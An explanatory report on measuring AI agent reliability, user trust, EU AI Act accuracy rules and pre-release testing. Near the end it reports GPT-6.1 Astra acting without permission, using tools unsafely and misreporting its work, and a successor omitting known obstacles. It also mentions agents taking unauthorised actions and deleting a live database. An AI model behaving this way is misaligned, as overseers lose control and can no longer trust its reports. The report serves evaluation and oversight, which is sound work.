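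Models from different companies are less alike, but they also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. This matters for voting because identical wrong answers can form a majority. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about twice the share the researchers predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. With only 17 such problems, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

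Results are more encouraging for models that check agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether this overlap is low depends on how often each model was wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either model, two independent checkers would overlap by 18% (0.09/0.51) if each were wrong on 30% of cases, but by less than 3% if each were wrong on 5%. The shop would have to measure how often checkers miss the same mistakes on its own refunds.

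Different models also fail together if they read the same bad source. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that someone who sees only the checkers' reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from several copies of one piece of evidence. If the shop's policy page is out of date, two excellent models will both approve a refund that the current policy forbids. Comparing the Air Canada chatbot's answer with the airline's bereavement page would have exposed the contradiction.

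The shop's best second checker is probably a short ordinary program that reads the payment records. It can check that the refund is no larger than the original payment and that nobody has already refunded the order. It can't detect a false promise in a message, so the language model is still needed for that, but the program's errors should have little in common with the model's.

Splitting the job among more agents may not help either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some hierarchies of agents took more unauthorised actions as they passed work down through more levels, even when they completed more tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend checking each important action against the original authorisation rather than another agent's summary of it.

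### What 299 clean trials show

The shop can now test whether fewer than 1% of requests fail. For 95% confidence, it needs 299 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. The 3/n rule used for robotaxis gives about 300. If one trial fails, the shop needs 473 trials in total.

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each fresh set of trials, but a 40% chance of passing at least one set in ten. The shop should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, so that it doesn't keep making trivial changes and retesting until the agent passes.

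Correlated trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the shop writes 30 cases and rewords each one ten ways, for 300 trials. If all ten versions of a case succeed or fail together, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. If the results for the m versions of each case have a correlation of ρ, n trials are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.3, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 81, and the bound is 3.6%. The shop would need about 1,100 such trials to match 299 independent ones.

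More trials don't help if the requests tested don't represent the ones the agent will get. Suppose the shop tests only simple requests, which make up 80% of the total, and the agent fails 10% of the complicated ones. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, even after 299 clean trials. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes separate NIST guidance that draws a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The simplest way to get a representative sample is to draw past requests at random from the envelope. The shop can then test complicated requests separately, with another 299 trials if it wants the same assurance for them.

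In the TEVV-Athlon draft, a company uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to what it wants to measure. For the shop, an Event could be replaying old requests, a Tool could be the program that scores them, and a Block could be payment accuracy. Where possible, the shop should score against answers prepared by staff. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake.

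The shop should also run trials designed to cause failures. Pan and colleagues suggest tool faults, misleading documents and requests to act on forbidden targets. The shop could put an outdated policy in the document store, or announce a freeze and then ask the agent to delete an order in a copy of the database. These trials reveal faults quickly, but they don't count towards the 299 because they are deliberately unrepresentative.

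According to Marks, the draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good one when people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). If engineers keep changing the prompt until the agent passes the same 299 requests, those requests no longer show how it will handle new ones. The shop can keep them to check that old faults have not returned, and draw new requests to estimate the failure rate.

### Permissions that grow with the evidence

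The shop's agent starts with a silent trial, in which it drafts decisions that customers never see. Staff then begin approving its proposals, and the shop has to decide which refunds the agent can issue without their approval.

Suppose an approval costs $2 of staff time and catches 90% of errors, and that an error loses the whole refund. If the failure rate is f, approval is worth its cost for refunds above 2 / (0.9 × f) dollars. To be cautious, the shop sets f to the upper bound from its trials.

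| Evidence from random trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Refunds the agent can pay alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | None |
| 59 clean trials | 5% | Up to $44 |
| 299 clean trials | 1% | All refunds in the envelope |

With a 1% bound, the break-even amount is $222, which is above the envelope's limit of $200.

This calculation doesn't suit rare, very large losses, so the shop needs fixed limits for them. The shop could stop all payments automatically once the agent has paid out $5,000 in an hour, which is well above normal. If that cuts the cost of a runaway payment from $50,000 to $5,000, the average cost of a failure falls from $64.40 to $19.40, although the agent fails just as often. The shop also doesn't let the agent delete records, however well it does in tests.

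Replit made similar changes. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the live code. These fixes address the failure directly, since an agent can't delete a live database without access to it. The company's announcement gave no figures for how many incidents they prevent.

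Pan and colleagues likewise advise limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked reliably in the field. They cite studies suggesting that fixed rules combined with monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions can support rapid rollback, though finding the cause of a fault remains difficult. They acknowledge that most recent tests of agents use simulated tasks or faults that researchers created, and that nobody has yet measured how much these controls improve reliability in the field.

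Reviewers may also catch fewer errors than the 90% in the example, because staying vigilant is hard when almost every refund is correct. The shop could measure this by occasionally adding wrong refunds to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Logging failures and retesting

After release, the shop records every failure with its severity, the versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools, and what staff did about it. It also records how many requests the agent handled. Suppose it finds 12 failures in 6,000 requests, fixes a fault, and then finds 15 in 15,000. The number of failures has gone up, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per 1,000 requests.

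Even so, the fix may not have worked. If it had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 6% of the time. Clustered failures weaken the evidence further. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with Waymo's disengagements, whose monthly numbers varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error on the trend from 0.011 to 0.016, so they could not distinguish the decline from chance.

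The shop should log near-misses too, such as an attempted deletion that the permissions blocked. In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents, mainly during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices include definitions of both incidents and near-misses, and that organisations should resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risks. Under the practices, an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions is not a control incident. The shop needs a separate category for those cases, because a refund that a fraudster obtained this way is still a failure.

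When the system changes, earlier test results no longer hold for the parts affected, so the shop retests those parts. For example, it retests payments and retries when it adds a new payment tool, and the agent's promises when it adopts a new refund policy. A new model can change any step, so the shop returns to the top row of the permissions table and requires staff approval for every refund until the agent has completed 59 trials without a failure. Reworded prompts probably need the same treatment, because it is hard to predict which replies they will affect.

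If preparing and scoring a trial takes five minutes, a full set of 299 takes about 25 hours of staff time. The shop can spare that time for two model changes a year but probably not for one every week, so it should test small changes together in batches. It also needs its supplier to keep the model version fixed, or at least to announce updates. Otherwise the supplier could replace the model under the same name, and the shop would keep relying on tests of the old model when paying refunds.

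## How users' confidence responds to success and failure

An online shop can run 299 trials before it lets an agent pay refunds, but most people who use AI have no such evidence. They rely on what others tell them about a system and on how well it has worked for them so far. Experiments only partly support the assumption, common among developers, that consistent performance builds confidence. People adjust to a system's record mainly when they can find out which of its answers were right. The confidence they gain also makes it harder for them to reject its next wrong answer.

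### A good record, with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

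The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. The three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 students, and the third assigned feedback at random.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much students relied on it, and the ten-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.

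The third experiment also shows that that reliance can lead students to abandon correct answers. Its final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 67% of students to switch after four confirmed successes, but only 21% after four confirmed failures.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors, rather than building up from a low level. This fits the second experiment, where reliance stayed high throughout. But confirmed success seems to have raised reliance too. In the first experiment, when students disagreed with the helpful assistant, it won over 80% of them in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students with feedback and 38% without it,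 a difference that is hard to attribute to chance in groups of roughly 50.

The set-up was unusual in that the researchers chose hard questions, on which students did no better than guessing, and allowed the assistant to lie. Few real assistants are wrong four times in a row, but in the second experiment an assistant that had been right half the time still persuaded 88% of students. People also rarely get quick feedback in ordinary use, because they tend to ask about things they don't know, and the results of advice about careers or money may take years to appear.

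### After people see an error

The best-known experiments on how people respond to errors predate chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants, who predicted how well business students would do or ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task.

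People who had seen the model's forecasts and its mistakes were less likely to choose it. In the largest study, which used the airline task and had 1,036 participants, 57% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. These percentages come from the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the same data. The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for their own.

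Some of this loss of confidence was justified. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Those who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16, which was still too many but much closer. Their mistake was switching to human forecasts, which were worse. Seeing people make larger errors did not consistently lower participants' confidence in human forecasts.

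It is less clear how far the result generalises. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the largest study to repeat an earlier one because some similar studies had given weaker results. The earlier study's effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform them (p = 0.11). The re-analysis confirms the largest study's calculations, but it isn't a new experiment. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) provide separate support in *To err is human, not algorithmic*. They found that trust and use fall more after an algorithm errs than after a person does.

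*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reached the apparently opposite conclusion that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The findings are compatible if people start out well disposed towards algorithms and turn against them after seeing mistakes. In the largest study of algorithm aversion, 54% of participants who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the model. People may be similarly well disposed towards language models. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which included feedback, LLM advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

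People can also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to past errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point failed to do so 44.4% of the time. The study counts every such failure as algorithm aversion, so the figures may include people who were sure of their own answer.

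People may be averse to algorithms partly because they believe algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found evidence for this in seven preregistered studies, and say the belief is often wrong. But it is correct for a fixed model, which will repeat its errors until somebody changes it. A user who expects such a model to learn from its mistakes will trust it too soon.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, denied fault, explained itself or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated failures, and denial worked worst. The participants' reaction seems reasonable, since an apology is little evidence that the next attempt will go better.

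### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

Users often see a published accuracy figure before they use a system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how long such a figure keeps influencing them. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some were told that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in trust came from the stated figure.

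Workers followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. When they initially disagreed with the model, its stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. Halfway through, they saw a screen showing that the model had been right on 80% of cases so far. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation.

A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. After people saw that the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect on their reliance. After they saw it get everything right, the higher claim still increased their reliance. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected reliance whether the stated figure was 50% or 90%. With this wider gap between the claims, the stated figure still affected reliance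 even after people had seen 55% accuracy.

A vendor's accuracy figure influences users, and experience with the system weakens that influence without always removing it. A hospital whose local results are worse than the vendor's figure should therefore show staff its own results. Yin and colleagues told users how many of the model's predictions had been correct, a summary that a nurse or driver rarely gets. They also found no effect from paying 10 cents for each correct prediction, but such small stakes provide little evidence about medical decisions.

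An exploratory analysis suggested that Yin's participants trusted the model more if it had been more accurate than they were, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Dietvorst's participants, however, often abandoned a model that had outperformed them. One possible reason is that they saw its errors one at a time, while Yin's participants saw only a total.

### What fifty good uses justify

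Suppose a translation app correctly translates 50 printed menus for a traveller. By the 3/n rule, she can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 6% of such menus. That is a reasonable basis for ordering lunch, but a weak one if she has a severe nut allergy. After only four right answers, the record that swayed the students in Jones's experiments, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 53%.

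The 6% applies only to conditions like those she has already met. If handwritten menus later make up 30% of her uses, she can't rule out from her record that the app will misread all of them, so her overall failure rate could be as high as 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 100% = 34%.

She also has to know that the 50 translations were right. If she would notice only 30% of errors, 50 uses without a noticed error put an upper limit of 6% on the rate of noticed errors, and so a limit of 20% (6% / 0.3) on the total error rate. If she can't read the original language at all, she may notice no errors, and her clean record is almost no evidence that the translations were right. The students who got no feedback were in the same position.

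### Updates that move the errors

An update can also make users' experience of a system out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied updates that make a system more accurate but cause new errors where users have learned to trust it. They call an update compatible if it fits users' experience of the earlier version. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

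Suppose a tool reads 1,000 forms, 900 typed and 100 handwritten. The old version reads every typed form correctly and misreads every handwritten one. Its user has learned this, so she reads the handwritten forms herself and gets 90 of them right. The new version reads all the handwritten forms correctly but misreads 60 typed ones. It therefore gets right 840 of the 900 forms that the old version got right, a compatibility of 93%.

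| Version and user's habit | Tool's correct forms | Correct forms after the user's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, user reads handwritten forms | 900 | 990 |
| New version, same habit | 940 | 930 |
| New version, user accepts everything | 940 | 940 |

Although the tool has improved by four percentage points, the results have got worse by six. A user who learns that the new version can read handwriting still doesn't get back to 990, because the new version's errors are scattered among typed forms.

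Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. Their remedy penalises a new model for errors the old one did not make, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. In the example, a version that kept all 900 typed forms correct and learned to read 40 handwritten ones would also score 940, and a user who kept her old habit would still end with 990.

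Giving up accuracy makes little sense when nobody reviews the output, because there are no user habits to preserve. Where people do review it, a developer should at least tell them which kinds of cases the system now handles worse. A general note that accuracy has improved could encourage them to check less just when their knowledge of the old system no longer applies.

### Confidence in the wording

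Users can also judge a language model's answer by how confidently it is worded. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence, based on the probabilities they assign to answers, with readers' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

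The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some students a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. On the final question, where the assistant was always wrong, hints persuaded 17% of students and conversations persuaded 42%, so the arguments added 25 percentage points. Students in the first experiment were also poor at telling whether a bad assistant was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

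### When high reliability lowers vigilance

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why people lose vigilance and skill when automation rarely fails. Designers automate what they can and leave people to do the rest and watch for faults. Even motivated people can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and manual skills fade without use. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

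Reviewers' loss of vigilance can cancel much of the benefit of a more accurate system. Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so errors get through in 1% of cases. A new version makes errors on only 1% of cases, but the reviewer, who now sees very few errors, catches just 20% of them. Errors then get through in 0.8% of cases, only slightly fewer than before, even though the system makes a fifth as many.

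Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

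This could mean that the doctors had come to depend on the highlights. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to procedures with or without AI. Critics also noted that the centres' total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of procedures.

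When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain lower detection even with the AI's help, so the patients or the workload probably changed too. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial and to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall the AI caused.

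Deskilling and persuasion need different remedies. A doctor who is out of practice needs regular sessions without the tool. The students misled by the helpful assistant hadn't lost any skill in half an hour. They gave up correct answers because they had good reason to think the assistant was more likely to be right.

### What people say in surveys

Unreliability was the most frequently cited concern about AI in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people around the world, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The category covers invented information, inaccuracies and the work of checking answers. The result shows that many people know these systems make mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the systems fail or whether worried people check answers more.

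Concern about AI systems evidently doesn't stop people from using them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. In their second experiment, students who had received four wrong answers without feedback rated the assistant as incorrect more often than students who had received four right ones, but they accepted its final answer just as often. A company that surveys its users' trust should therefore also measure what they do with wrong outputs.

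Public opinion of self-driving cars is much less favourable. In a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. The survey predates the robotaxi failures of 2026. Most respondents had probably never ridden in a self-driving vehicle, so Waymo's crash record seems to have had little influence on their answers. People who have never used these cars still share the road with them, and can vote and complain to regulators.

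### Design responses

Showing users a system's uncertainty can help if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the models' internal confidence, readers estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is one of the better-supported remedies because it improved people's judgment rather than just making them more cautious. But it doesn't help when the confidence scores are uninformative, as GPT-5.2's were on the airline tasks.

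General warnings seem to have little effect. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues told every student that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. In the second, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 89% of students. A warning about a specific weakness, such as "this app often misreads handwriting", is probably more useful because users then know when to check. But the developer has to find the weakness first and revise the warning after every update.

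Other remedies aim to make people use good systems more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Reich and colleagues suggest highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn. Both remedies could help when people avoid an algorithm that performs better than they do, but they could do harm when it performs worse, because people may rely on it more than they should. Any claim that a product learns should also be true.

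Prompting users to check answers gives them the feedback that mattered in Jones's experiments, but one person's checks accumulate slowly. Someone who verifies one answer in ten will have checked only five after 50 uses, and if all five are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%. An organisation can lower this bound by pooling checks. If 200 employees each verify one randomly chosen answer and find no errors, the bound is about 1.5%.

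The checks need a source other than the system itself, such as the original document. The organisation should report the results by type of task so that employees learn where the tool fails. It can also plant cases with known errors, as the online shop could do with wrong refunds, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would give reviewers both practice and feedback. But it takes time, and managers may be tempted to cut the checks first because of the savings from a very reliable tool.

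## What a law and a developer require before release

Employees can check a tool's answers only after its release, so someone else has to decide beforehand how reliable it must be. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will make this a legal duty for the makers of certain systems. In September 2026, OpenAI applied its own rule when it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's results in internal tests.

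The two rules cover different products. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in Article 15, from those for general-purpose models, in Article 55. GPT-6.1 Astra is a general-purpose model, so Article 15 would not have stopped its release. Article 15 could apply to a company that used such a model in a high-risk product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. But lawmakers and developers both have to decide how much evidence is enough, and neither has yet published a number.

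### The text of Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack to "an appropriate level", and to "perform consistently" on all three counts for its whole life. "Consistently" appears to mean that the level must hold over time, which is a weaker requirement than getting the same result on repeated runs. An agent that handled 90% of refund requests correctly every month would be consistent in this sense even if it failed a request one day and got the same request right the next.

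Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must declare its accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. A badly chosen metric can make a poor system look good. In a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of patients but miss every septic one. Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect the declared accuracy, such as poor light for an eye-screening tool.

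Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require this. A backup helps only if it still works when the main system has problems. Waymo's remote staff were a backup, but during the San Francisco power cut they received more requests than they could answer.

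Some systems keep learning after release, and their biased outputs can become the data they learn from. Suppose a recruitment tool chooses 100 people for interview from two equally large and equally good groups. It slightly favours group A, which gets 60 of the interviews and therefore about 60% of the jobs. The tool then learns from these hires to favour group A more strongly. If each round of learning multiplies the odds that an interview goes to group A by 1.5, the group gets 69 interviews in the second round and 77 in the third. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that engineers retrain once a year on its own past choices, although the bias would grow in the same way.

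### Human oversight and monitoring after sale

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists accuracy and robustness among the EU AI Act's requirements, along with risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Providers must show that they comply through a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against those requirements.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The declared accuracy matters because an overseer who doesn't know where a system fails has little basis for overriding it. But oversight can't fully make up for poor accuracy, and it works less well when a system's good accuracy has made reviewers inattentive.

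Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Without this data, the duty to perform consistently would be almost impossible to check, because a test before release cannot measure how a system performs after a hospital buys new cameras or admits different patients.

### Which systems, and from when

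A system can be high-risk because it is a product already covered by EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one. A diagnostic tool sold as a medical device would probably qualify this way. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* lists critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement as examples. An online shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk on either ground. Driverless cars have their own European approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

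The Act originally gave companies until August 2026 for the listed uses and a year longer for regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first deadline to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, had told reporters that the delay was meant to get standards and guidelines ready first and was "not about backing down".

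### The missing standards

If a company follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has listed in its Official Journal), regulators assume that it meets the corresponding legal duty unless somebody shows otherwise, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the duty requires and defend its answer.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards for high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline. A presentation on the Council of the EU's website gives the new deadline as August 2026. The Parliament's timeline gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake, because the Commission revised its request only in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

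Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and explains that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. A company could therefore get its presumption of conformity from a standard with faults that commenters had already pointed out. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

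By October 2026, there was one harmonised standard, on quality management. A company can follow it and still not know how accurate its product has to be. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg, shows that the standards on logging, transparency and human oversight were still in draft. BSI, the British standards body, issued the human-oversight draft for comment on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

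A separate draft standard covers accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing terms, requirements and guidance for all sectors. Such a general standard could set out how a provider should measure and report accuracy, but it probably won't establish whether finding 60% of septic patients is enough.

### Whether "appropriate" can be enforced without numbers

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define Article 15's main terms. Nolte and colleagues also find legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. A provider can't tell in advance whether 90% will satisfy a regulator, and a regulator who objects has no figure to cite.

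In practice, companies may rely on paperwork. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the duty into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. These checks are useful, but a provider could pass both with a system that did badly in every test.

A single numerical threshold in law would create other problems. The revised sepsis model had a specificity of 83% at one health system and 96% at another when set to find the same share of septic patients, so a legal minimum of 90% would have allowed its use only at the second. Courts also routinely apply standards without numbers. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, though it never decided how accurate a chatbot must be. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what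 counts as appropriate mitigation, with stricter controls where the risks are greater.

Regulators can also enforce a declared accuracy figure without deciding what "appropriate" means. Suppose a provider declares 95% accuracy, and a hospital checks 400 randomly chosen cases and finds 360 correct. That is 90%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the declared figure is wrong for that hospital and a regulator can act on it. But if the provider had cautiously declared 85%, the declaration would be accurate, and the regulator would have to argue that 85% was too low.

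Article 15 is therefore probably enforceable against systems that are plainly bad or that perform worse than their providers declared. Enforcing it against borderline systems will be much harder until standards or court decisions give regulators something to compare them with.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

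Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests, the model carried on without asking the user for permission or used external tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. One improvement was that it was less likely to give up when a task got difficult. These results may be connected, since a more persistent agent will more often try to get round an obstacle that it should have reported to the user.

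The model was meant to do longer jobs with less human help, which makes both failings worse. A user who sees only the final report can't refuse an unauthorised step before it happens and has to rely on the report being true.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes its system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, in most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

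That is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The successor may report its work far better than GPT-6.1 did and still be slightly worse than GPT-6. Outsiders can't tell, because Jain's explanation included neither GPT-6.1's failure rate nor the pass mark.

### What each stage of release requires

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's path to the public into three stages, which are research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates its safeguards as well as the model itself.

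During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on the model to behave well, so the evidence mainly has to show that the restrictions around it are adequate. As more people get access, evidence about the model's own behaviour matters more. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

At each stage, the company judges whether the protections together are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, a standard no more precise than the EU's "appropriate". Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review that judgment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

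### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the evidence the company collects on whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI uses fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limits. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) dates OpenAI's article to 3 December.

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks. OpenAI's tests, for example, check whether an agent bypasses an explicit refusal, exceeds its permissions or hides an obstacle from the user. Fixed tests are the best way to compare two versions and to find out whether an old fault has come back. But people write each test after learning of a failure, so a perfect score is little evidence about failures that nobody has thought of yet.

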